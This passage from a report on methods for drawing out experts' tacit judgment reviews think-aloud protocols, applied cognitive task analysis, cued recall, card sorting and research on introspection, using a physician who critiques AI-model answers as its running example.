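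The students who disagreed with the experts may not have made a mistake, since nobody is wrong to like a jam that professional tasters dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes people form after thinking about reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. They still think this change in attitude can do harm, because people often arrive at satisfactory preferences without analyzing their reasons.

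The larger problem for annotation is that the students were not experts. They had not been trained to describe jam, so the reasons they could give may have poorly reflected what they tasted. A physician has the words to describe a drug interaction and can check a reason against what she knows about potassium. I expect that giving reasons is more likely to distort her judgment of whether an answer is clear, or whether its tone would frighten a patient. Her impression of these things may be reliable but hard to put into words, so she could end up marking the answer down for whatever fault is easiest to name.

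Verbal overshadowing is a related effect in which describing something makes a person worse at recognising it. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

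In 2014, more than twenty laboratories repeated the experiment using a plan they had registered in advance. The loss was 4 percentage points when people described the robber immediately after the video, and 16 when they waited twenty minutes. The effect appears to be real, but it is smaller than first reported and depends heavily on timing.

Ericsson (2002) discusses the effect within his and Simon's theory, whose procedures encourage people to express their thoughts freely. Asking a witness to describe a face is a different request, so the robbery experiments are not evidence against thinking aloud. The experiments are also quite different from critiques, because the witnesses described a face they could no longer see, and faces are notoriously hard to put into words, while the physician is judging text that stays on the screen as she writes. The effect might matter more for a radiologist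 or a designer who has to describe an image and then judge it from memory.

### What gets into the record

Thinking aloud can capture the cues an expert attends to, roughly in the order they come up. It can also capture options the expert considers and rejects, which a critique can easily omit because they don't affect the verdict. The expert will usually mention an anomaly if they look for what is missing, as the physician did with the kidney test.

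Thinking aloud does not capture the process of recognition. Ericsson and Simon put the time needed to recognise something familiar at 50 to 100 milliseconds, and say that nothing enters short-term memory before the result does. The physician can say "potassium", but cannot report how the two drug names stood out from the rest of the list. Ericsson and Simon compare well-practised steps to a compiled computer program, which runs faster but leaves its intermediate results unavailable.

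A cue can consistently influence people's choices without their mentioning it. In a 1935 study by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters had all been scrambled in the same way. When an anagram had several solutions, they tended to choose the one that fitted the pattern, but did not report noticing it.

Experts can still say a good deal while thinking aloud. In the 1940s, de Groot gave strong chess players unfamiliar positions and had them think aloud while choosing a move. Ericsson and Simon argue from later work that experts have not automated their thinking, since they voice plans, evaluations and reasoning that contribute to their superior performance. This seems to conflict with Clark and Estes's claim that the vast majority of expert knowledge is automatic, but both could be partly right. A chess master may recognise a promising move at once and then spend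 several minutes checking it, and a think-aloud record would mostly capture the checking.

Thinking aloud should work better when a physician has to puzzle over an answer than when she rejects it at a glance. Even on a hard case, the record will have gaps, because people tend to stop talking when the work is most demanding, which may be when they make the judgment.

For very quick judgments, Ericsson recommends letting people finish and then immediately asking them to recall their thoughts. He expects a fairly complete report if the task took about 5 to 30 seconds. For longer tasks, thinking aloud gives more detail. If the physician rejects an answer in eight seconds, it would be better to let her work in silence and then immediately ask what went through her mind, without asking her to defend the verdict.

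## How can an expert be probed about a case in front of them?

After the physician has judged an answer, the case is still on her screen, so an elicitor who can also see it can point to a sentence and ask what she thought of it. The main method of this kind came from an effort to make the critical decision interview quicker and easier to learn.

### A shorter method for the Navy

In the 1990s the US Navy wanted its training courses to cover more of the thinking behind skilled work. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) reports that the Navy's course designers worked under time pressure, and that the Navy told them to interview experts but gave little advice on how. In practice they relied on existing documents and on whatever an instructor could say about his own expertise.

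The CDM was too hard for new interviewers to pick up quickly. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, recalls that they had trouble getting a suitable incident out of an expert and often began probing before they had a clear timeline. She led the team at Klein's company that developed applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA), which divides the work into three simpler interviews and a table for the results. Militello and Hutton (1998), in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, presented it to a wider audience as a toolkit for practitioners.

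The first interview, the task diagram, takes about 20 minutes. The interviewer asks the expert to break a task into three to six steps and say which ones require difficult thinking. The physician might say that she reads the question, works out what a good answer would need, compares the model's answer with that, and gives a verdict. If she says the second step is the hardest, the interviewer knows to spend the remaining time on it. A firm would need to do this once for each kind of work, not for each answer.

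### The knowledge audit

The second interview is the knowledge audit. Each probe covers one skill that research on expertise has found to be stronger in experts than in novices. The interviewer explains the skill in everyday language and asks for an example from the expert's own work. The right-hand column below gives possible versions of the probes for a physician who reviews model answers.

| Probe | What experts can do | A version for the physician |
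|---|---|---|
| Past and future | Work out how a situation arose and where it is heading | What would happen to this patient next week if he followed the advice? |
| Big picture | Keep track of how the parts of a situation fit together | What do you have to keep in mind about the whole case? |
| Noticing | See cues and patterns that novices miss | Did anything jump out at you that a student would have read past? |
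| Anomalies | Spot what is unusual, including what should have happened but didn't | What did you expect to find that wasn't there? |
| Tricks of the trade | Work efficiently without cutting corners | Do you have a quick way of telling whether an answer like this is sound? |
| Improvising | Depart from standard procedure when it won't work | Would you ignore the usual guideline here? |
| Self-monitoring | Notice when their own performance is slipping | Is this the sort of answer you might get wrong when you're tired? |
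| Equipment | Know when their equipment is misleading them | Did the confident wording nearly persuade you? |

To turn an expert's example into something a novice can use, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert relied on, then why the situation would be hard for someone with less experience. One fire officer, asked about noticing, mentioned the sound of victims breathing inside a burning building. In response to the follow-up questions, he explained that he and his partner both stop, hold their breath and listen, and that novices sometimes mistake their own breathing for a victim's.

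The probe about tricks of the trade is meant to elicit knowledge that formal documents rarely contain. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005), which includes its own version of the audit, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the floors she could see on downtown buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman points out that no standard operating procedure would include such a rule.

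In its original form, the audit still depends on memory, because the expert has to think of the examples. In *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017) used the task diagram and the audit with four transplant surgeons in Edinburgh. The interviews produced useful detail. For example, a surgeon who trusts both the donor organ and the colleague who retrieved it may start operating before the liver arrives, while a novice doesn't know the retrieving surgeons well enough to take that risk. But the surgeons sometimes struggled to recall a specific case, and explained that they didn't remember the cases in which their expertise had prevented a complication.

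An elicitor interviewing an annotator can avoid this problem by asking the probes about the answer on the screen. This narrows the audit, because one answer will rarely offer a good example for all eight probes, and an elicitor who insists on all eight will get some forced replies.

### The simulation interview

ACTA's third interview is closer to annotation, because the interviewer supplies the case. The expert works through a challenging scenario and then lists its main events, decisions and judgments. For each, the interviewer asks what the expert would do, what they think is going on, which cues led them to think so, and what mistakes an inexperienced person might make.

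Militello and colleagues give the example of a fire officer who considered a fire in a badly constructed building on a cold night. He chose to attack the fire and account for the residents by name. He judged that the building might collapse and listed the signs he would watch for, such as cracking walls, groaning floors, and metal girders that click and pop. A novice's likely mistake would be to ventilate the attic, which would draw the fire upwards and spread it.

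The scenario can be a page of text, and the team was surprised to find that realism mattered little as long as the case was challenging. The case doesn't have to be an emergency either. In *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, an interview study of anaesthesia care, researchers constructed charts of complex everyday situations from earlier observations and showed them to experts.

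Scenarios take time to prepare. Morozova and colleagues developed one for their surgeons but could not use it with all of them, so they left out the simulation interview. They estimated that it would add an hour and a half of interviewing, plus the work of creating and testing the materials. They also found it hard to judge how much detail a scenario needs. With too little, an expert can only give hypothetical answers, because the decision depends on the patient, the staff and the equipment available.

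Paid annotation largely removes the first of these drawbacks, since the question and the model's answer already exist, but it doesn't remove the second. A physician given only a few lines about an elderly man with an infection may say "it depends", though what it depends on is worth recording.

Another advantage is that several experts can work on the same case. If two physicians disagree about the trimethoprim answer, their replies to the simulation probes might show why, which their verdicts alone would not. For example, one may have considered the missing kidney test a serious fault, while the other assumed that somebody had already done it.

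After interviewing several experts, the analyst combines the results in a cognitive demands table. Its usual columns are the difficult element, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies that experts use. For the physician, the difficult element might be judging whether an antibiotic is safe alongside other drugs. This is difficult because each drug looks harmless alone, and a common error is to check only whether the antibiotic treats the infection. The cues are the two older prescriptions and the missing kidney test. This row would contain most of what her original critique left out.

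### Testing ACTA on beginners

To test whether beginners could use ACTA, Militello and colleagues recruited 23 graduate students, mostly from psychology programmes, who knew nothing about the jobs they would study. Twelve studied fireground commanders, and 11 studied naval electronic warfare technicians, who analyse signals for threats. All attended a two-hour workshop on CTA. Eleven of the 23 then received six hours of ACTA training, while the other 12 prepared interviews in whatever format they thought best.

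Each student led one interview and observed another. They then had four hours to turn their notes into a cognitive demands table, a set of learning objectives and revisions to a training manual. Specialists in each field and researchers at Klein's company rated the results.

Raters classed 93% of the entries in the ACTA-trained students' tables as cognitive, meaning that they concerned a mental skill or challenge and not just a fact or a routine action. Specialists judged that 95% of the firefighting content and 90% of the electronic warfare content was knowledge only highly experienced people would have. The learning objectives for firefighting were 92% accurate, but those for electronic warfare were only 54% accurate. Militello and colleagues suspect that the technical vocabulary caused the errors, because the specialists could sometimes tell what a student had meant even though the wording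 was wrong. An elicitor who is new to medicine could easily garble a physician's reasons in the same way.

These figures are much weaker evidence for ACTA itself, because the students without ACTA training did about as well. The researchers were surprised to find so few differences between the groups. The trained students felt more confident about leading an interview, at 4.18 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25, but that doesn't mean they gathered better material.

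The groups were small, and the students varied greatly in how comfortable they were as interviewers, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Militello and colleagues also suggest that the introductory workshop narrowed the gap, because it taught everyone to fill in a cognitive demands table, and some untrained students may have used its headings to plan their questions. If so, much of the benefit came from knowing what kind of content to look for, and a form with the right headings might do much of what the interviews do. The study cannot confirm this, since no group worked without the table.

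The researchers also tried to count how often different students had found the same cognitive demands, but gave up because the entries varied too much in detail. One student might write "look of the smoke" and another "color and movement of smoke." Both entries may come from the same remark by a fire officer, but a trainee could learn what to look at only from the second. A critique would be similarly unhelpful if its writer mentioned "the patient's medications" without naming the two that matter.

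After the test, the team simplified the simulation interview. They dropped the question about alternative interpretations and courses of action because the students had trouble telling it apart from the one about novices' errors. That was reasonable for a course designer's tool, but an elicitor collecting critiques would do better to put the question back, because an option that an expert considers and rejects is not always a beginner's mistake. The physician's thought that a three-day course might be acceptable, for example, was sensible.

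Militello and colleagues suspected that ACTA, because it is simplified, gathers more superficial information than the CDM does, but they had no good way to measure the difference.

### Watching a recording

In cued recall, an expert watches a recording of a task and describes what they noticed or decided. White and colleagues had trauma team leaders watch recordings of their own resuscitations. Researchers can also show many experts a recording of the same operation, but this mainly prompts them to recall what they know about operations of that kind.

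In *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, Dias, Zenati and colleagues used a recording in the second way. They filmed one coronary bypass operation from start to finish and edited the film into 14 clips, one for each step. Nine experts watched the clips individually: three surgeons, three anesthesiologists, and three perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. The interviews produced just over 16 hours of audio, or about an hour and three-quarters per expert.

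After each clip, the interviewer asked the same questions about decisions, important communications, possible problems and ways to prevent or solve them. Follow-up questions covered the factors behind each decision and the people involved in each communication. The researchers counted 137 cognitive processes, made up of 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. All nine experts mentioned deciding when to take the patient off the heart-lung machine.

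The total of 137 includes everything any of the experts mentioned. One physician compiled it from the recordings, and the researchers deliberately filtered nothing out. A safety checklist appears twice, once as a communication and once as a strategy. A long list is useful for designing a course, but it doesn't show how much any one surgeon thinks about during an operation.

The questions were also broader than the method's name suggests. The interviewer asked "What problems may occur during this step?", which an expert could answer without having noticed anything in the clip. So the 43 pitfalls are things that can go wrong, such as bleeding where a graft joins an artery, rather than anomalies the experts spotted in this operation. Dias and colleagues also did not interview anyone without the video, so the results may come more from going through the operation step by step than from the clips.

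For an annotator, the equivalent would be a recording of her screen. The elicitor could replay the moment when the physician scrolled from the answer back to the question and ask, "What were you looking for here?" This would be most useful for long answers, such as a forty-page contract review or a large piece of code, where an expert may forget by the end what bothered her near the beginning. For a two-paragraph answer, the text is probably enough of a reminder.

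### Withholding information or time

All the techniques so far rely on the expert to describe her thinking. Hoffman also proposed two kinds of task that alter the case, so that the expert reveals what she needs by what she does. In a limited-information task, the expert does familiar work without some of the information she normally has, and must ask for what she wants. In a constrained-processing task, she works under an added restriction, such as a time limit or an instruction to answer one narrow question instead of doing the whole job.

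An elicitor could show the physician the question about the urinary infection with the patient's medications removed. She might ask for the medications first and, on hearing "lisinopril and spironolactone," ask for a recent kidney test. The order of her requests would indicate which cues she considers most important. Her requests would also reveal the missing test without anyone asking what was missing, so this kind of task is particularly good for finding what a case leaves out.

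A request doesn't prove that the information affects her judgment, though. Doctors learn standard lists of questions, so she might ask about kidney function out of habit. The elicitor could discourage this by allowing only three requests. The elicitor could also ask after each one, "What would you do differently if the result were abnormal?"

In a constrained-processing task, the elicitor might show the expert the full question and answer for ten seconds, hide them, and ask for her verdict and anything she remembers. She would probably remember what stood out most. But rushing her can change her judgment as well as reveal it, and a developer doesn't want to train on a ten-second verdict. The result would be better evidence of what she notices first than of whether the answer is safe.

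These tasks take some preparation, since whoever removes the medications must already suspect that they matter. They could learn this from an ordinary interview with another physician. The expert's list of requests also needs more work before it could be used as a critique, because it shows what she wanted to know but not why.

### One interview for 102 anesthesiologists

CTA studies usually involve a few experts and one or two skilled interviewers. Paid annotation involves far more people, so the most relevant precedent may be *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (Militello, Salwei and colleagues, 2023). In it, 102 anesthesiologists at several sites worked through four realistic simulated emergencies, and interviewers asked them about their decisions after each one.

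The interviewers came from varied backgrounds and worked in different places, so the researchers standardised the interview technique and gave everyone focused training. Ordinary conversational norms also made the interviews less effective, probably because a good interviewer has to ask a senior doctor to explain something that seems obvious, or repeat a question after a vague reply, and polite people don't usually do either.

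The researchers analysed the interviews in stages, beginning with 64 transcripts. They broke the accounts into parts and found that decision processes differed between emergencies, in keeping with the different challenges each one posed. They also read each account as a whole and found that anesthesiologists had interpreted and managed the same case differently. This variation is encouraging, because a badly standardised interview might have drawn similar stock answers from everyone, but it doesn't show how many cues the interviewers missed.

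Standardising interviews probably sacrifices some depth, because an interviewer has less freedom to pursue an unexpected remark when a hundred interviews have to be comparable. Militello and colleagues warned in their 1997 report that even the simpler ACTA interviews cannot be conducted by rigid rules alone, because the interviewer has to judge whether each reply contains anything useful and when to ask for more. The large study did not compare its interviews with freer ones of the same anesthesiologists, so the size of the loss is unknown.

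The table below compares the techniques. Its entries on what each technique targets are based on the design of the questions or tasks, not on comparative trials.

| Technique | Needs a case? | Needs a recording? | Needs a live elicitor? | Cues | Anomalies | Rejected options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task diagram | No | No | Yes, briefly | No; it finds the hard steps | No | No |
| Knowledge audit | No, but a case spares the expert's memory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, through the improvising probe |
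| Simulation interview | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | If the elicitor adds a probe | If the elicitor restores the dropped probe |
| Cued recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the questions concern the recording | Yes, on the same condition | If the elicitor asks |
| Limited-information task | Yes, with details removed | No | Yes, or a program that supplies the details | Yes, through the expert's requests | Yes, especially absences | No |
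| Constrained-processing task | Yes | No | A program could run it | The most prominent ones | Only those that stand out quickly | No |

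## How much more do experts report when they are probed?

The most direct way to measure what probes add is to have experts describe a task without them, then with them, and check both accounts against a full list of steps. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports such a test at the University of Southern California. The task was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a doctor cuts through the front of the neck to open the airway.

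Three expert surgeons taught the procedure on video. Each then took part in a CTA interview, first describing the procedure unprompted (free recall) and then answering probes. The researchers compared the videos and both parts of the interviews with a list of 46 steps, made up of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

While teaching, the surgeons left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. In the interviews, they mentioned an average of 20 steps unprompted and 31 once the interviewer prompted them.

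The prompts therefore recovered 11 of the 26 steps missing from free recall. That is a large gain, but the average surgeon's account still lacked 15 steps, or a third of the list. The surgeons were describing a short procedure they were used to teaching, so an interview about a messier task could easily leave out more.

The figure for decisions is the most relevant to critiques and also the least certain. With three surgeons and five decisions, there were only 15 chances to mention a decision, so one more mention would have changed the average by almost seven percentage points. The rise from 20 to 31 also combines all three kinds of step. The added steps could be mostly actions, in which case the prompts recovered less judgment than the total suggests.

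In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a CTA interview. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The researchers rated the CTA account about 70% more complete and accurate than the unprompted ones.

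The CTA condition had only one surgeon, so we can't tell how much of that difference came from the method and how much from the surgeon, who may have been good at explaining things. The visual aids and instruments are more informative for annotation, because they made the surgeons' descriptions of the steps more complete without any probing. A model's answer on the screen may likewise help a physician give a more complete description.

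### Where the full list comes from

To say that an expert omitted 70% of what they could have said, a researcher needs a complete list to compare against. No such list exists for most skilled work, so researchers make one by interviewing experts, often with cognitive task analysis (CTA).

*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) compares what three colorectal surgeons said while teaching a colonoscopy with what they said when probed. The researchers told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible, then filmed them teaching. An investigator reviewed the videos and interviewed the surgeons with probes. The researchers used the interviews to make one checklist of 26 steps and another of decisions, then scored the videos against both. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps, and 43%, 25% and 38% of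 the decisions.

The scoring is circular because everything on the checklists came from the interviews, so the interviews could not fall short of them. If a surgeon said something useful on video that never came up in an interview, it earned no credit. If the researchers had made the checklists from the videos and scored the interviews against them, the interviews would probably have had the omissions instead. The study shows that probing produced steps and decisions missing from the teaching, but it can't show what fraction of the surgeons' whole knowledge was missing.

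Pooling the three interviews lowers the scores further. If only one surgeon takes a precaution, it still goes on the list, and the other two lose a point for not mentioning something they don't do.

The checklist also includes items that a surgeon might leave out for ordinary reasons. One is obtaining informed consent, which may have been settled before the lesson began. Another is removing polyps, which comes up only if the patient has some. A third is marked "optional", although the researchers say they kept only essential steps. The number of decisions is also uncertain, since the article gives it as 14 in some places and 16 in others. Surgeons probably omitted some items because their knowledge of them was automatic, but the percentages don't distinguish those from items they had no reason to mention.

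The cricothyrotomy study has a better design because its list came from a CTA with three other surgeons. The surgeons who taught the procedure could therefore miss items on it even when probed, and they did. But the list and the prompted accounts still came from the same kind of interview. If CTA questions are good at getting surgeons to name decisions but poor at getting them to describe how tissue feels under the blade, both would omit the feel of the tissue, and the prompted accounts would look more complete than they were.

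In the shunt study, an eleventh surgeon approved the finished CTA protocol. That is a reasonable check for mistakes, but a reviewer who performs some steps automatically might not notice if they were missing.

The agreement among the three studies is also weaker evidence than it would be if unconnected groups had run them. Sullivan and Richard Clark both worked on the colonoscopy and shunt studies, and the cricothyrotomy study took place at the university where they did the colonoscopy study. The estimate that experts omit about 70% of decisions therefore comes largely from connected researchers who used similar methods to study surgical procedures.

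A list from outside the interviews would be more convincing. For the trimethoprim answer, a pharmacist could list the known dangers from reference books before seeing any critique. This would fairly test whether a critique covers established facts, but it would miss most of the physician's tacit judgment, which is less likely to be in a reference book. A more independent list will therefore contain less of what CTA is supposed to find.

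It is also unclear whether a critique should cover everything on a list. A surgical trainee needs every step of an operation, but a reader of the physician's critique mainly needs the few features that made this answer unsafe. A critique that gave equal emphasis to all ten things a doctor might check would score well for completeness but hide which of them led the doctor to judge the answer unsafe.

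### More time, another try or another expert

The prompts came after free recall and took extra time, so just asking the surgeons "Is there anything else?" might have produced part of the gain from 20 to 31 steps.

After each colonoscopy, Sullivan and colleagues asked the surgeon to describe the procedure again in detail and add anything left out the first time. They say the surgeons still left things out, but they scored only the videos, so there is no figure for how much the second description added.

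In the cricothyrotomy study, the surgeons mentioned about 18 of the 46 steps while teaching, calculated by subtracting the reported omissions, and 20 in free recall afterwards. The second unprompted account was hardly fuller than the first, which is rough evidence that repetition alone doesn't draw out what probes do.

However, the two accounts may have contained different steps. A surgeon who mentioned 18 steps in one and 20 in the other could have covered 25 or more in total. People who recall the same material a second time often remember a few things they missed before, even as they forget others. The surgeons also described the procedure from scratch the second time, and they might have recalled more if they had tried to fill gaps in their first account.

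A fair trial of probing would have every expert give an unprompted account, then randomly assign them to two groups. For the next twenty minutes, one group would add whatever they could on their own while the other answered probes. Judges who didn't know which group an account came from would count the relevant additions and the mistakes. If the first group did nearly as well, most of the gain from probing would come from the extra time rather than the probes themselves.

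Asking another expert might also help. Sullivan and colleagues cite work in other fields suggesting that a valid CTA needs two to five experts, though they say that nobody knows the right number for surgery. If two physicians notice different faults in an answer, their two short critiques together may contain as much as an interview with one of them. The colonoscopy study could have tested this by scoring the three surgeons' teaching as a set, but it reports only their individual scores. Pooling critiques can't recover a step that every expert performs automatically and none mentions.

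### What nurses knew and textbooks lacked

Researchers can also judge what interviews add by comparing their results with what the profession has already written down. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter did this in *Critical decision method* (1993), a study of 17 experienced nurses who cared for premature and critically ill babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before laboratory tests confirmed it.

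When the nurses described such incidents without probes, they tended to leave out the cues they had used or to mention them only in general terms. In the CDM interviews, they named many specific cues. The researchers found that 25 of the 70 cues did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time.

Klein describes one of the cues in his book *Sources of Power* (1998). Adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, but premature babies become less irritable. If a baby who had always cried when a nurse weighed it was silent one day, an experienced nurse would take the silence as a warning.

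This comparison avoids the circularity of the surgical scores because the literature did not come from the interviews. But it shows only that the interviews found cues the literature lacked, and patiently asking the nurses for a written list might have found some of them too. It doesn't establish that those cues are reliable signs of infection, or that the nurses had really relied on the cues they reported.

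For a developer, new content is probably a better measure than total content. A language model's training data will include a good deal of nursing literature, so the 45 cues already in print would add less than the 25 unpublished ones.

Counting cues can still miss what an interview contributes. In a later study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), Militello used the CDM to find out how nurses detect necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel infection in newborns. Militello interviewed nineteen nurses from three hospitals for an hour and a half to two hours each, asking them to recall a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, then others in which they had suspected it wrongly or missed its early signs.

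The false alarms matter because almost every early sign also appears in healthy babies. Nursing textbooks listed the common signs, but often without grouping them. The interviews showed that nurses grouped the signs and responded differently to different combinations.

| Group of signs | Examples | What an experienced nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs in the gut | A swelling abdomen; hidden blood in the stool; vomiting | With one or two of these, begins to suspect the disease and watches for more |
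| Signs of infection | A change in colour or activity; more pauses in breathing; the "look of the baby" | If these accompany two or more early gut signs, usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge |
| Late signs in the gut | A hard or discoloured abdomen; no bowel sounds; visible blood in the stool | Calls a doctor immediately |

A count of signs alone would show little gain from these interviews, because the books already had the common ones. The interviews added information about how the signs fit together and when each one matters. A critique of the trimethoprim answer could also leave out this kind of information if it named both older drugs without saying that the danger came from the combination.

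The coding was also fairly reliable for cues. When two raters independently coded 24 stages of the nurses' accounts, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.81 on cues but only 0.50 on the nurses' actions.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five newer ones. The newer nurses had all worked in nursing for at least two years, which she suggests may have been long enough to develop good strategies. Five people are also too few to reveal anything but a large difference. The interviews seem to have captured what working nurses know and textbooks leave out, but they don't show that only the most senior nurses could have supplied it.

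### When simpler methods do better

A firm with an hour of a physician's time could use a technique other than an interview. Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues compared the options in a series of experiments that began in the 1980s, when builders of expert systems wanted to know which technique produced the most rules for the effort.

*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (1990) compared a structured interview and a think-aloud protocol with card sorting and laddering, two tasks that people don't normally do at work. In a card sort, the elicitor writes the names of items on cards, and the expert repeatedly sorts them into piles and names the feature that separates the piles. In laddering, the elicitor builds a hierarchy by asking set questions, such as what the examples of a category are or how to tell one member from another.

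The think-aloud protocols produced little knowledge for the time they took. The two artificial tasks compared well with the interview and were quicker. This surprised many people, because sorting cards seems much further from an expert's real work than talking through a case.

One likely reason is that people thinking aloud mention only what the case requires. An expert identifying three specimens may never need the rule that distinguishes a fourth, whereas a card sort makes the expert consider all the specimens. The experiments were also about classification, which suits sorting tasks particularly well. A card sort would probably have revealed little about how the fire chief changed his assessment when the storm sewer exploded.

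So the results don't rank the techniques for every purpose. Shadbolt and Burton later co-wrote a 1995 review with Hoffman and Klein that discusses such comparisons and some cautionary tales about elicitation. Leu and Abbass quote the view that CTA still has no best practice or general methodology, and say that the choice of method depends heavily on how the knowledge will be used.

The comparison suggests an inexpensive alternative to interviewing annotators. The elicitor could give the physician twenty model answers and ask her to sort them into piles in whatever way seemed natural. She might group several accurate answers because they all "read like a textbook," then look for what they had in common. A developer would learn what distinctions she draws across many answers, but less about how she judged any one of them.

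### Does the fuller material teach better?

Extra content is worth having only if someone can use it. The best evidence on whether they can comes from training studies that compare people who took a course based on CTA with people who took another course.

Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013), in *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training*, combined studies of such training in a meta-analysis and found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person trained this way would do better than about 81% of the comparison group, which is a large effect for any kind of teaching.

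The effect varied considerably with the CTA method and the setting, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular interview would achieve. There were too few studies to say with confidence which method works best. Feldon had also argued for CTA in work with Clark, which is a reason to want an independent calculation, though it doesn't make this one wrong.

According to LearnLab, an earlier meta-analysis by Lee found an even larger average effect of 1.72, from 39 comparisons in seven studies. But those comparisons measured the change from before training to after it, so the figure includes everything the trainees learned, not just the advantage of CTA. Clark, in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, reports that CTA-based healthcare teaching improves learning by an average of 45% over current methods of task analysis. This percentage can't be compared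 directly with either effect size.

The main problem with all these figures is that a course based on CTA usually differs in several ways from the course it is compared with. In one trial that LearnLab describes, people learning to use a spreadsheet scored 89% after direct instruction based on an expert's strategies and 64% after guided demonstrations from a commercial course. Those given direct instruction also finished faster, averaging 29 minutes compared with 49. The CTA may have supplied better content, but the courses also used different teaching methods, and one was made specially for the trial.

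Another trial, of radar repair training, had a similar problem. Students on a redesigned course solved more than twice as many faults as those on the existing course, and took less time. Both groups had scored the same on knowledge tests beforehand. The redesign drew on CTA, but any careful redesign of an old course might have produced some improvement.

A trial with medical interns comes closer to comparing a prompted explanation with an unprompted one. The interns were learning to insert a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. One group heard a lecture based on a CTA of two experts, while the other heard an expert explain the procedure from memory, without prompting. Both groups had the same amount of time for questions and practice, and the same access to equipment.

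The interns who heard the CTA-based lecture scored higher on a written test. When they later treated real patients, they needed fewer attempts to get the needle into the vein and less help from the senior doctor. These results are good evidence that the extra material was useful, because the researchers measured what the interns could do rather than how much of a checklist the lecture covered.

The CTA-based lecture drew on two experts and the other lecture on one, so some of the advantage may have come from the second expert. Someone had also turned the interviews into a lecture, and that work could have improved the explanation as much as the probes did. A firm that pasted a physician's answers to probes straight into a critique would skip that step.

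## Are the reported cues the ones that drove the judgment?

When an elicitor questions her, the physician says she rejected the trimethoprim answer because of the two older prescriptions and the missing kidney test. A pharmacist could confirm that both are good reasons, but they may not be why she rejected it. Perhaps the answer reminded her of a bad one she had read that morning, or its clumsy wording put her off. She may have found the potassium problem only when the elicitor asked her to explain her decision.

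Her critique would still be correct about medicine, so a model could learn something from it. But it would not contain the judgment the firm paid an interviewer to recover.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for their reasons, people work out what would plausibly lead to such a judgment and report that, although it feels to them like remembering. They are often right, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

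In their best-known experiment, the researchers pretended to run a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have affected them, nearly everyone said no.

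Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied that the stockings' position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. They also suggest that shoppers may habitually put off choosing the first things they see. A shopper with that habit could truthfully say that she had compared the weave of each pair and still not know why she chose the last one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stockings as evidence against introspection are wrong about what introspection is supposed to report.

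A study by Nisbett and Bellows is closer to professional judgment. Women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre, rated her on four qualities, and said how much each of five details had influenced them. The details included whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The researchers varied the details between readers so they could calculate each one's actual effect on the ratings. Observers who had not seen the file predicted how much such details would influence their own judgment.

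The readers' reports matched the real effects almost perfectly for ratings of intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible she would be. The observers' predictions closely resembled the readers' reports and were about as accurate on all four qualities. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on shared beliefs about what influences people.

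Those correlations compare group averages across only five details, so they reveal little about what any one reader knew. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objects to treating the similarity between the two groups as evidence that the readers lacked access to their own thinking, because a reader relying on memory and an observer relying on common sense could give the same answer.

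If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the physician's reasons are most trustworthy when her training clearly specifies what should count. They expect auto mechanics to be fairly accurate about how they diagnose ignition trouble. The danger of combining these three drugs is standard medical knowledge, so her account is probably accurate. But another physician could have written the same account without asking her, and a model could find it in a textbook. Her reasons are less trustworthy when she judges whether an answer is clear or sympathetic, because she has no such rule to follow.

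### Defending a choice they didn't make

In 2005, the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment that used a more direct way to catch people inventing reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it.

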